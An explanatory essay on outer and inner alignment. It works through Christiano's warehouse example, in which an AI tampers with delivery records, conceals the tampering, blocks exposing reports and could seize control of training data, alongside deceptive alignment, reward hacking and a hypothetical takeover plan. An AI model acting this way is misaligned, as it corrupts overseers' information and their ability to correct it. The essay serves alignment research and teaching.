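# Outer and inner alignment, and whether overseers can predict the consequences of AI-proposed actions

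## What outer and inner alignment mean, and what an overseer has to predict

Outer alignment and inner alignment are two parts of the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Outer alignment is about whether the training objective, the score developers use to tell good behaviour from bad, ranks behaviour the way people would want. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues that objective, and nothing else, even in situations that are new to it. The terms date from 2019, and researchers have since used them in several slightly different ways.

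### How training works

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and an objective used to score it. An algorithm called gradient descent then works through examples, repeatedly adjusting the weights in whatever direction would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own actions. A person or a program assigns rewards to these actions, and gradient descent makes the well-rewarded kinds more likely.

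After enough rounds, the model does well in the kinds of situations that came up in training, but it is not guaranteed to do well in others. Researchers call a difference between the training situations and later ones a distribution shift.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same rewards, so the training scores cannot show which rule the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects. If it heads for the red objects, it can still navigate but is not pursuing the intended goal.

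### Where the two terms come from

The same paper coined "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", but it covered a narrower subject than the terms do now. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser under this definition because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its human designer did the searching.

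If training produces a network that does its own searching, there are two optimisers with two criteria. Gradient descent selects networks by the *base objective*, which the programmers wrote. The network selects its outputs by what Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-objective* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), which nobody wrote and which is whatever went along with good scores in training. They compare this to evolution, which selects for the spread of genes and produced human brains that plan and pursue goals. Yet people mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this analogy.

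This leaves two gaps between what the programmers intended and what the network pursues. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, which is a gap between people and the machine. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which is within the machine learning system. The paper leaves open that developers might avoid the inner problem by preventing training from producing mesa-optimisers.

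The paper's main concern among inner alignment failures is deceptive alignment, in which a model has learned what the base objective is but pursues it in training only because doing so serves a different aim. Its training scores look like those of a model that values the base objective for its own sake.

Later writers often drop the search inside the network from the definition of inner alignment and keep the rest. *AI Deception* (2025) describes the inner problem as how developers can ensure, even with a perfectly specified reward function, that a model pursues the intended objective and not a proxy that merely correlated with it during training. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, moved further from the original wording in a 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, and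 inner alignment as the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

Definitions also differ on where outer alignment ends and inner alignment begins. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for learning, which includes the training data as well as the loss function that scores errors. By that definition, the red doors in the training data are a flaw in the proxy. Under the 2019 scheme, an agent that searches for red things has an inner alignment failure, because the reward for reaching doors was correct.

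In most of these uses, outer alignment broadly means that the objective ranks behaviour as people would want, and inner alignment means that the model robustly pursues its training objective and no other.

### Christiano's two steps

Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for two stages of a plan. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he described the first stage as developing an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". The second is building a system that has internalised that objective, or at least is not optimising for anything beyond it.

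Christiano uses the division but doubts that the real problems will fall into outer and inner ones. When he works on step one, he prefers to assume a setting where any small number of decisions matters little and retraining can correct mistakes, which his essay *low stakes alignment* calls low-stakes.

Step one becomes a question about prediction when we ask where the objective comes from. For many tasks it can come from an overseer, the person, with or without AI help, who evaluates what an AI proposes or does. The overseer judges which of two attempts is better, a model learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning then optimises for the predicted judgment. Christiano worked on this technique, and it appeals to him partly because it rests on a plain assumption, that the overseer can tell which attempt is better.

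An overseer sometimes cannot predict what an AI's proposed action would do. Christiano's example is an AI that drafts an infrastructure bill, which involves both searching for a bill that scores well (optimisation) and working out what a given bill would do (prediction). Developers can push the optimisation past human ability by using more computing power. It is much less clear how to do the same for prediction, and Christiano thinks this is the core of the problem. An overseer who cannot tell which of two bills would turn out better has no sound basis for rewarding either.

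The longer an overseer waits before grading an AI's action, the less the overseer has to predict, but the more room the AI has to manipulate what the overseer will look at. Suppose an AI writes an email for someone to send to a friend. If the sender grades the draft before it goes out, the grade is a *foresight reward*, a score based on what the overseer expects to happen. An AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far better than the sender which kind gets an answer. If the sender waits for the friend's reply, the grade is an *outcome reward*, a score based on observed results, and the sender can judge the email about as well as the AI could. Christiano also considers a longer delay, in which the sender looks back over three years of the friendship and all the messages in it.

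In December 2022 Christiano briefly described how supervision might still work. Developers randomly sample an AI's decisions for evaluation by an overseer, who can question AI helpers about a proposal before judging it. Suppose the evaluations are good enough that any bad action, meaning one the AI knows people would dislike on reflection, would predictably get a low reward. Then, as far as the model can tell, the objective ranks actions by how good they are, and gradient descent selects a model that tries to produce good ones.

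He named two main ways this could go wrong. The evaluations may not be good enough, or the model may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it earns high reward only to serve its own long-term aims and pursues those aims once its situation no longer resembles training. The AI helpers are meant to address poor evaluations, but they don't directly address deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model would pass even good evaluations.

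Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, discusses deceptive alignment alongside *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by corrupting the measurements or misleading the people who assign it. He considers both failures plausible and expects that, if they are real, clear experimental evidence will probably arrive before any disaster.

### An AI that runs a warehouse

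In the 2021 interview, Christiano described an AI that handles warehouse logistics from a remote data centre. Parcels go out, and information about the week, including delivery times, goes back to the data centre. Perhaps months later, developers label that week as good and add it to the data for the next round of training.

An AI that aims at good logistics and an AI that aims at good numbers will act alike as long as honest work is the best way to get good numbers. But the second AI also has a motive to tamper with the measurement of delivery times and, in the extreme case, to seize control of all the data coming back.

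There can be good reason to score the AI on reported results. The less people understand a domain, or the less time they have to look into it, the stronger the case for doing what the AI suggests and seeing what happens. In his 2023 talk, Christiano pictured AI systems designing and running warehouses that hardly any human understands in detail.

Suppose, to take his case a step further, that the AI proposes replacing the warehouse's tracking system. It forecasts that average reported delivery time will fall by a fifth, and the forecast is accurate. Before approving the plan, the overseer would have to foresee:

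- whether parcels will reach customers any sooner, or whether the new system will merely stop the clock earlier, say at the last depot and not at the customer's door;
- what the new software will do with lost and returned parcels, since leaving them out would improve the average;
- whether any record outside the new system, such as customer complaints or the drivers' own notes, would still reveal a discrepancy, and whether anyone would look;
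- who or what will be able to edit the delivery records, including the ones that later go into training the AI;
- whether staff could bring the old system back if they found a problem after a month.

The early items are about logistics, on which the AI may have had far more data than any person. The later ones are about the overseer's ability to notice and correct a mistake.

Christiano defines a bad action as one the AI knows people would reject on reflection, so the overseer only has to foresee the consequences about as well as the AI can. If the company that makes the new scanners goes bankrupt and nobody could have predicted it, the evaluation may still have been sound. But if the AI's forecast depends on the clock stopping at the depot, and the overseer approves the plan because they believe the vans will take shorter routes, the overseer rewards something they would have turned down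 had they understood this.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same situation with cameras. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm looks for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people regardless of what is happening. The prediction model in effect "knows" about the tampering but does not report it. Such unreported knowledge is called latent knowledge.

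An outcome reward would not help the overseer here. A month after the change, the log shows deliveries running a fifth faster, but the new system produces that log, so the overseer can't tell from the log alone whether deliveries are actually faster.

Suppose someone does find out. The developers repair the tracking and add the episode to the training data with a low score. Christiano points out that two policies fit this new data point equally well, because both avoid the behaviour that earned the penalty. The model might learn to leave the figures alone and concentrate on logistics, or it might learn that if it ever interferes with them again, it must make sure no one can record the interference as bad. In 2023 Christiano still thought it unclear which policy gradient descent would reach.

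He also described another way things could go wrong, which he considered "radically more speculative". The AI might not care about delivery figures at all and might want something unrelated, such as paper clips. It might run the warehouse well because good scores lead training to produce more models like it. Such an AI could propose honest tracking systems for years.

As of late 2025, leading researchers thought overseers had not yet faced the hard version of their problem. Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and needed AI help mainly because there was so much to read. He added that inner alignment failures had already appeared, but in forms that were easy to detect. Jan Leike, his colleague at Anthropic, agreed in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment had so far been "on easy mode", because people could read and understand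 the outputs. Once they could not, Leike expected the work to feel like improving a score on a test that no one could look at or fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of AI-assisted oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down with models well beyond human ability.

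Three questions remain open, the first being whether the division between outer and inner alignment holds. When an AI learns to hide its tampering, the problem starts with a poor evaluation and ends with a goal that nobody intended, so it could count as a failure of either. Daniel Ziegler, then at Redwood Research, met a similar difficulty in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Following Christiano, Ziegler divides alignment into the difficulty of giving a good training signal and the danger of rare, irreversible mistakes. He placed deceptive alignment mainly with the irreversible mistakes but called it a mix, because a model can pass training under a perfect signal and fail afterwards, and a weak signal makes the overseer easier to fool.

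The next question is whether an overseer with AI help can predict a proposal's effects well enough when the AI that made it knows more about the domain.

Catastrophic actions belong to the last of these. Staff can reverse most bad decisions about a warehouse, but not one that puts every record permanently under the AI's control, and a single approval would be enough to cause that. Such an action could be identified in advance through the objective, which would give it a very low score, or by a separate judge, whose verdict the model must never violate.

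## Does the division hold when failures are sorted by it?

In one version of the warehouse example, developers have penalised the AI once for changing its delivery figures, and it has learned the worse of the two possible lessons, that it may interfere as long as nobody can record the interference as bad. Months later, it changes the figures again and blocks the reports that would have exposed it.

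Whether that is an outer or an inner alignment failure depends on the definition, and several definitions don't specify details that can reverse the answer.

### Ways to judge an objective

Under Hubinger's definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Alex Turner (2022) quotes this version in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, an essay that argues against the whole approach. The definition concerns only policies (rules that pick an action for each situation) that maximise the expected value of r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s. The expectation is taken over every situation the system will ever meet, so it doesn't matter which examples came up in training.

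Whether the warehouse failure is outer or inner depends on what r is. It is outer if r is the number that ends up in the data set, because the best policy then takes control of that number. It is inner if r is the score developers would give if they knew what had happened, because the best policy then never tampers. The two versions of r agree on every week in the training data, including the week that earned the penalty, so the data cannot show which one the developers "really" used.

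Assuming unlimited training data does not settle whether a failure is inner or outer. Hubinger has argued that deception is always an inner alignment failure under his definition, because a deceptive model must misbehave on some data point, where unlimited training would catch it. But the warehouse AI's second round of tampering produces a data point with a good score, so training on it would not correct the tampering. Turner raises a related problem for reinforcement learning in general, which is that a model's current policy affects the data it later learns from. For example, someone who likes candy and avoids dentists never collects reward data from the dentist's office.

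Another approach considers only the scores that developers actually gave in training. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly. The warehouse failure now looks inner, since the developers correctly penalised the only tampering in the data. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that this approach still needs a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good actions, the failure is still inner. If it means rewarding good actions taken for good reasons, the failure is outer, because the developers rewarded the AI's honest behaviour in the weeks after the penalty, when it was only waiting for a safe opportunity to tamper.

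The classification can also change over time. If developers keep retraining the AI on new data, the training set will eventually include the concealed week, with a good score. A third round of tampering would then follow bad feedback and count as an outer alignment failure, even if the AI's aims had stayed the same. For systems that keep learning, Shah suggests treating everything before the AI begins to carry out its harmful plan as training.

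Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) first defines the two failures by applying the original reward function to the new situation. When a model competently does something undesirable, the failure is outer if that function would give the behavior a high score and inner if it would give it a low one. Ngo warns that when the new situation is very unlike training, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. Tampering with the reward function causes a more direct problem, because the altered function gives the behavior a high score and the unaltered one gives it a very low score. Ngo does not choose between them and puts tampering in its own category.

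A commenter on Shah's analysis made a stronger objection to this kind of test, and Shah agreed with it. A score that nobody gave in training had no effect on the model, so it is odd to use that score to classify the failure.

Ngo's next refinement avoids the objection by sorting failures by cause, according to how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. A failure is clearly outer if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and inner if the model was strongly disposed to generalise badly whatever the rewards. For the warehouse, this means finding out whether the AI would have learned from ten more penalties to leave the figures alone, or only learned more about what gets caught. The question has an answer, but one episode of tampering is not enough to find it.

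John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a broader claim in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He argues that if the training process optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure, whether or not the model has goals of its own. In his example of evolution, birth control is an outer failure and masturbation is an inner one. This view gives a clear answer for the warehouse case, but it also classes nearly every failure that worries people about deployed systems as outer, which leaves little use for the word "inner".

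### Internal goals and generalisation

Researchers also disagree about inner alignment. The 2019 version, which Hubinger restated to AXRP (2021), concerns the objective that a model follows internally. On that view, the verdict on the warehouse depends on what is going on inside the AI, and at least three possibilities fit the same behaviour:

- The AI wants high numbers in the data set. If the training objective was the recorded number, the AI has adopted it perfectly. It is inner aligned, and the whole failure is outer.
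- The AI wants something unrelated, such as paper clips, and protects its scores only for that purpose. This is an inner failure.
- The AI has no internal objective, only a collection of habits that happen to include hiding evidence. The 2019 definition of inner alignment does not apply to it.

If inner alignment means correct generalisation from good feedback, all three are inner failures. Ngo's second framing is closer to the 2019 view. He defines a model's goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the model's estimates of those outcomes' value. A model that has learned no such goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

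| What decides the case | Verdict on the concealed tampering | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy under the objective | Outer, if the objective is the recorded number | Inner, if the objective is the judgement of fully informed developers |
| Feedback given in training | Inner | Outer, if good feedback must also reward good reasons |
| The score in the new situation | Neither; Ngo gives tampering its own category | Outer by the altered score, inner by the unaltered one |
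| How easily better rewards would have prevented it | Unknown | Outer, if a few more penalties would have worked |
| The goal inside the model | Outer, if the AI wants high recorded numbers | Inner, if it wants something else |

### Sorting failures and planning research

Shah tested how consistently experts use the terms by presenting two stories to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI writes changes to a codebase, and programmers reward it for useful ones, always judging correctly during training. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. The second story is the same, except that the AI notices it is in training and writes useful code to trick the programmers while it plans to take over.

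Most of the group called the shorter story outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the longer one inner misalignment. But the longer story only adds detail to the shorter one. If that detail makes the failure clearly inner, the shorter story should at least be ambiguous.

Someone who thinks secret planning is unlikely could reasonably call the shorter story "probably outer" and change their mind on hearing more. Shah doubted that this explained the answers, though one commenter said they had reasoned roughly this way. The quiz was small and informal, and people quickly revised their answers after discussion. It is decent evidence that experts' snap judgements are unreliable, but weak evidence against any particular definition. Shah accepts that each definition gives consistent answers once someone specifies the details it leaves open. He also thinks some cases are easy to classify,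 such as simple video-game experiments in which the reward is a line of code.

Shah advises using the division, if at all, to structure a plan rather than to sort failures. Developers would choose what counts as good feedback, build a process that supplies it, and look for new situations in which the AI would still act badly. Even here, he would avoid the words "outer" and "inner", because if good feedback must take account of an AI's reasons, inspecting its internal workings for deception becomes part of the outer half, where most people would not expect it. He would rather talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what information the model has that the oversight process lacks.

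That last item describes the warehouse case better than either label does. The AI knows it has altered the figures and the developers do not, whichever definition in the table is used.

The post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* attributes the confusion to applying the terms to narrow systems. Suppose developers reward a question-answering AI for correct answers, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. An objective for answering questions doesn't seem to need to mention kidnapping, so the failure looks like inner misalignment. If the AI is general-purpose, the objective plainly should cover kidnapping, and the failure looks like outer misalignment. The post proposes deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. That would work for the warehouse too. Developers could assign "do not edit the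 records" to the objective, since an AI able to edit the records has already gone beyond logistics.

The fullest defence of the terms is a comment on that post, which separates two meanings that people often mix up. The first meaning describes threats. Outer misalignment is catastrophe caused by bad reward signals, and inner misalignment is catastrophe that happens whether or not the signals were bad. The second meaning describes parts of a safety plan, where outer and inner alignment are two conditions that together would be enough for safety. Guarding against a threat doesn't always require meeting the matching condition. For example, developers can guard against an inner misaligned model without achieving inner alignment by using "AI control", meaning safeguards that limit the harm the model could do.

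This removes much of the confusion over the warehouse. The developers can say that their plan lacked a reward process able to withstand this AI, and separately ask whether better rewards would have prevented the harm. They may still not know the answer, but they no longer need it to repair the plan.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger similarly uses the division to list reasons why alignment might be hard. The concealed tampering involves both the outer and the inner problem. So does one of his examples of inner misalignment, in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards during training became misaligned more broadly. The flawed rewards were an outer problem, and the models' bad generalisation from them was an inner one.

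Hubinger prefers to divide the risk from inner misalignment by type of training. In early 2024 he estimated a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophic problems from scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20 to 25% from large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks that affect the world. By late 2025 he had lowered the pre-training estimate to between 1 and 5% because larger models trained only to predict still behaved like predictors. It is hard to imagine evidence of that kind changing anyone's estimate for "inner misalignment" as a whole.

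### Whether a plan needs such a good objective

Turner's complaint is about the two-step plan itself, which he thinks makes alignment harder than it needs to be.

Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a proposal will produce, and they train the AI to seek high grades. The resulting AI cares about grades, so it has no reason to prefer a proposal that produces diamonds to one that exploits a flaw in the grader, and a capable AI will search for proposals that do so. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will always have such flaws.

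He also argues that no physical reward system can be safe for an AI to maximise, even one that penalises tampering. Suppose an honest week in the warehouse scores 1 point, a week with altered records scores 2, and the first alteration incurs a one-off penalty of 50 points. Over N weeks, an honest AI scores N points and one that tampers scores 2N − 50, so tampering comes out ahead after week 50. A larger penalty only delays that point. With the 50-point penalty, tampering still comes out ahead eventually if the AI discounts future points, provided it values each week at more than 98% of the week before. The argument applies to an AI that aims at its long-run score, which Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce.

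Turner instead thinks of reward as a chisel. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat only has to shape the dog's habits in a useful direction; it need not represent the trainer's final goal. He argues that people acquired their values in much the same way. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising the output of his brain's reward circuitry, so by the usual definition his loyalty to his friends is an inner alignment failure. Turner treats this as modest evidence against the two-step plan, about one bit, which roughly halves the odds in the plan's favour.

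Christiano answered part of this in comments on a draft. He wrote that the reward does not have to match exactly what people want, but it has to track it closely enough, in the situations the AI can reach, that the AI cannot predict where the two differ. In the comment defending the terms, outer alignment likewise only has to hold for the AI that developers actually have, with its actual abilities. A grader therefore does not have to withstand every conceivable proposal. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, but the warehouse example still fails it, because the AI there could predict exactly where the recorded figures and the real deliveries would differ.

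Hubinger has conceded more, saying in a passage Turner quotes that the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was to assume that an aligned model is built by finding a good loss function and then a model that optimises it. He later proposed a looser version, in which a reward for reaching gold coins succeeds if the AI ends up caring about gold coins. This holds even if a fake video could fool the person pressing the reward button, as long as the AI doesn't want to fool them. Hubinger added that in practice developers would probably still need more reward data to rule out an interest in silver coins and to discourage deception.

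One reviewer of the essay accepted its picture of training as a chisel but thought it made alignment harder, since it leaves developers with less control over what they get. Turner calls predicting how a model will generalise the central problem, and he had not yet worked out which internal motivations would lead to good outcomes. The warehouse penalty, for example, could have produced an honest AI or a secretive one, and his theory did not predict which.

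The essay makes a good case that the two-step plan is optional, but a weaker case that there is an easier way. Turner's most useful claim for overseers is that feedback matters most early and midway through training, while a model's values are still forming and people can still supervise it fairly well. He argues that a very capable AI that did not want to change could secretly switch off its own learning, and then feedback would no longer matter. If he is right, overseers may never need to grade the plans whose consequences are hardest to foresee. Ngo's third framing, which covers AIs that keep learning after deployment, gives a reason for caution, because it may be much easier to change such an AI's beliefs about what people will catch than to change its goals.

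### Assumptions about the environment

Christiano has called outer and inner alignment useful for intuition, but he thinks they don't divide the problem cleanly enough to make good research problems. He gave two examples of how they could have misled him. If he had assumed that models generalise correctly whenever the objective is good, he might have neglected how they generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't, which he considers a core issue. He might also have relied on rewarding models for very long-term predictions, which he thinks is basically a dead end, if he had assumed that models try to minimise their training loss.

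In the 2021 interview, he told Filan that three ways of splitting the problem give roughly the same division. One separates finding a good objective from getting the AI to adopt it. Another separates good behaviour in situations like those in training from good behaviour elsewhere. The last separates behaving well on average from avoiding fast catastrophes.

Christiano imagines a system that works well but decides, once in every quadrillion decisions, to start killing people. If training covers a trillion decisions, the chance that the failure shows up there is about one in a thousand. If copies of the system then make ten trillion decisions a day, it should happen about once every hundred days. The situations need not have changed, so strictly speaking this is not a distribution shift. Christiano would still group it with distribution shift, because both kinds of failure come from something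 too improbable to appear in training.

He most often splits the problem into the low-stakes setting and avoiding catastrophes. For the second part, he assumes that developers can recognise a catastrophe, and tries to build a system that never causes one, even in unfamiliar situations. He expects none of the three splits to match the set of techniques that finally works.

He prefers this one because the low-stakes assumption is about the world in which the AI operates, so researchers still have to design the whole algorithm. He told Filan that assuming a model will adopt whatever objective developers train it on is like helping yourself to "some sort of magical ingredient". Researchers who make that assumption will tend to find solutions that depend mostly on it.

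When failures are sorted this way, the category of the warehouse case depends on facts that people can investigate. If customers' complaints reach the developers by a separate route and retraining takes a week, the developers can correct the second round of tampering, so it is a low-stakes failure. If the AI can permanently cut off every source of information about its deliveries, the stakes are high, and the quality of the next reward hardly matters.

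Shah objects that the real world is always high-stakes, so the split cannot classify real failures. Ngo finds the split useful for deciding when to shut down a misbehaving AI, but harder to apply to training, because that requires forecasting how AI will affect the wider world. Both objections are fair if the split is used to sort failures. But Christiano uses it to choose what to work on first, which only requires the low-stakes setting to be clearly defined and simpler than the real world.

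## Why a good objective is enough when no single decision matters much

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, developers can train the AI on the decisions it faces, so they don't have to think up the difficult ones in advance. When the world changes, the AI may do badly for a while, but it adapts as they retrain it. His 2021 essay argues that developers therefore mainly need a good objective.

Assuming that the stakes are low is a strong assumption. It would be false if AI systems anywhere could quickly corrupt the training process, or seize resources before retraining changed their behaviour.

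### How much the AI can lose

Suppose an AI receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and responds with outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, for T decisions in all. In the warehouse, xₜ could be one morning's orders and yₜ the delivery plan for that day. Christiano's bound on the AI's losses uses three more quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the total utility people can expect if the AI gives output y at step t and an aligned AI makes every later decision.
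- ρ (rho) is the largest possible difference between Uₜ(y) and Uₜ(y′) for any two outputs y and y′. It is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the latency. Developers can train on everything up to step t before the AI has to make decision t + k.

The goal is to get within O(ρk√T) of the total utility an aligned AI would have achieved over T decisions, where O means "at most some fixed multiple of". The product ρk is roughly the damage an AI can do before retraining corrects it. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the AI makes more decisions.

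If we ignore the fixed multiple and set ρ to 1 and k to 10, the bound over 10,000 decisions is 1 × 10 × 100, or 1,000. The AI could lose at most 10,000 over those decisions, so the bound limits its loss to 10% of what is at stake. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10,000 out of a million, or 1%.

Now suppose that one of the million decisions could cause a loss of 1,000,000, while each of the others could still cause a loss of at most 1. Since ρ is a maximum, it rises to 1,000,000, and the bound rises to 10 billion. But the most the AI could lose is about 2 million, so even an AI that always made the worst choice would satisfy the bound. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is the whole amount at stake, and ρk√T can never be smaller than that, however many decisions there are.

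### Adding up the losses

Christiano derives the bound for k = 1 and expects longer delays to work in much the same way. Let aₜ be the output that an aligned model of similar ability would have given at step t. The regret is the utility people would have got from an aligned AI throughout, minus the utility they actually get. With three decisions, that is

U₁(a₁) − U₃(y₃).

In the first term, every decision is aligned. In the second, the AI has made all three decisions itself, and none are left for an aligned AI to make. (Christiano's essay defines regret with the opposite sign but then sums the losses in this order.)

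The step that makes the derivation work is that Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁), at least on average over what the next input might be. Both describe a world where the AI made its own decisions up to step t and an aligned AI makes the rest. Now add up what each decision loses compared with the aligned one:

[U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)] + [U₃(a₃) − U₃(y₃)].

The second term cancels the third and the fourth cancels the fifth, which leaves the regret. The same cancellation works for any number of decisions.

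For example, suppose three aligned decisions would be worth 100. The AI's first decision loses 3, so U₁(y₁) and U₂(a₂) are both 97. Its second is as good as the aligned one, and its third loses 2, so the final utility is 95. The regret is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5.

The terms cancel only because U assumes that later decisions are aligned. That assumption also affects which situations count as low-stakes. The online notes *low vs high stakes alignment* illustrate this with a puzzle. Suppose a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, each harmless alone, and an AI brings them about one at a time. If an aligned AI could take over after the 99th and stop, the first 99 steps cause no loss and the last causes all of it. ρ is then enormous, and the setting is high-stakes. But if each precondition makes the catastrophe one percentage point likelier no matter who takes over, each step causes a hundredth of the loss.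 The actions are the same in both cases, but only in the first can someone still stop the process.

### Where the argument needs convexity

None of this depends on how the AI learns. Christiano still has to show that training keeps the total loss to about √T. He does this using online learning, the theory of algorithms that have to act while their data are still arriving.

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves a √T bound for convex losses even when an adversary chooses them. At each round the algorithm has weights wₜ, suffers a loss, and takes a step of size η against the gradient gₜ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The proof compares it with any fixed weights u. A smooth convex function never falls below its tangents, and therefore

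loss at wₜ − loss at u ≤ gₜ · (wₜ − u).

Whenever the current weights do worse than u, a small enough step against the gradient brings them closer to u. The distance to u can't fall below zero, which limits how much worse the weights can do in total. If they start at a distance D from u, no gradient is larger than G, and the step size is η, the total excess loss over T rounds is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Setting η to D/(G√T) makes this bound DG√T.

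If the loss is not convex, the inequality can fail, because the loss may have several local minima and the gradient may lead to one unrelated to u.

Christiano also needs a slightly different result from the textbook one, which compares the algorithm with one fixed set of weights. He compares each version of the AI with its own aligned counterpart, which improves as the AI does, and he expects similar methods to cover this case. He would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training, although he thinks that result would be somewhat harder to prove.

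The factor k may be larger than necessary, though. For feedback that arrives τ rounds late, Orabona gives a bound that grows with √(τT). If that carried over to the example with a million decisions and a delay of ten, the bound would be about 3,200 instead of 10,000.

### Do neural networks keep learning?

Christiano doesn't claim to have a proof for neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights, but he gives two reasons to expect a similar bound. First, if gradient descent misses the best weights, that hurts unaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, a satisfactory alignment method already has to include an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires. The second reason depends on having such a method, and none exists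 yet.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves part of what is missing, a √T regret bound for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, where the loss is nearly convex. The required width is far beyond that of any real network. It grows with the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so ten examples would take around 10³⁶ units in each layer, ignoring constants.

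In practice, then, the question is an experimental one. Christiano wrote in 2021 that every experiment he knew of was broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his view if the evidence went the other way. Some evidence now goes the other way. Researchers have found that networks can lose plasticity, meaning that after long training they get worse at learning new things.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the table that represents words). Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Most of the larger models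 improved at first because the other languages helped, but all of them eventually got worse. The two smallest models declined right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model declined after the seventh. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. This decline in the ability to learn, called plasticity loss, also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout training.

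*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives one mathematical explanation, which is that early tasks can move the weights into a region that gradient descent never leaves, because every later gradient points along the region and not out of it. If so, the best model that training could have found at the start may be out of reach later, and it becomes harder for the trained model to do well in the comparison Christiano wants to make.

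Other evidence favours Christiano. Most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether this abruptness causes networks to lose their ability to learn. When they blended each task into the next, on two image tasks and two artificial text tasks, the networks kept much more of that ability. Warehouse orders probably change gradually more than they change suddenly. However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline even under an unchanging mix of languages, which suggests that avoiding sudden changes won't be enough on its own.

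The tested models are tiny by current standards, and developers can fall back on training a new network from scratch on all the data collected so far. That takes longer than updating the old one, so k increases. The low-stakes argument still holds, but only if people can safely wait longer for each correction.

### Why not assume the AI succeeds at its objective?

Rohin Shah suggested that researchers could avoid questions about gradient descent by assuming that the AI is trying to maximise the true reward, or by looking for a reward function under which every optimal policy would be good for people.

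Christiano replied that he was "quite scared of assuming optimality". Assuming it would hide how many examples training needs. It would also allow schemes that no real training run could carry out. For instance, two AIs might debate a question in front of a judge, with one giving random answers. A perfect optimiser would prepare for the rare occasions when a random answer was a devastating rebuttal, but a real model would almost never encounter one.

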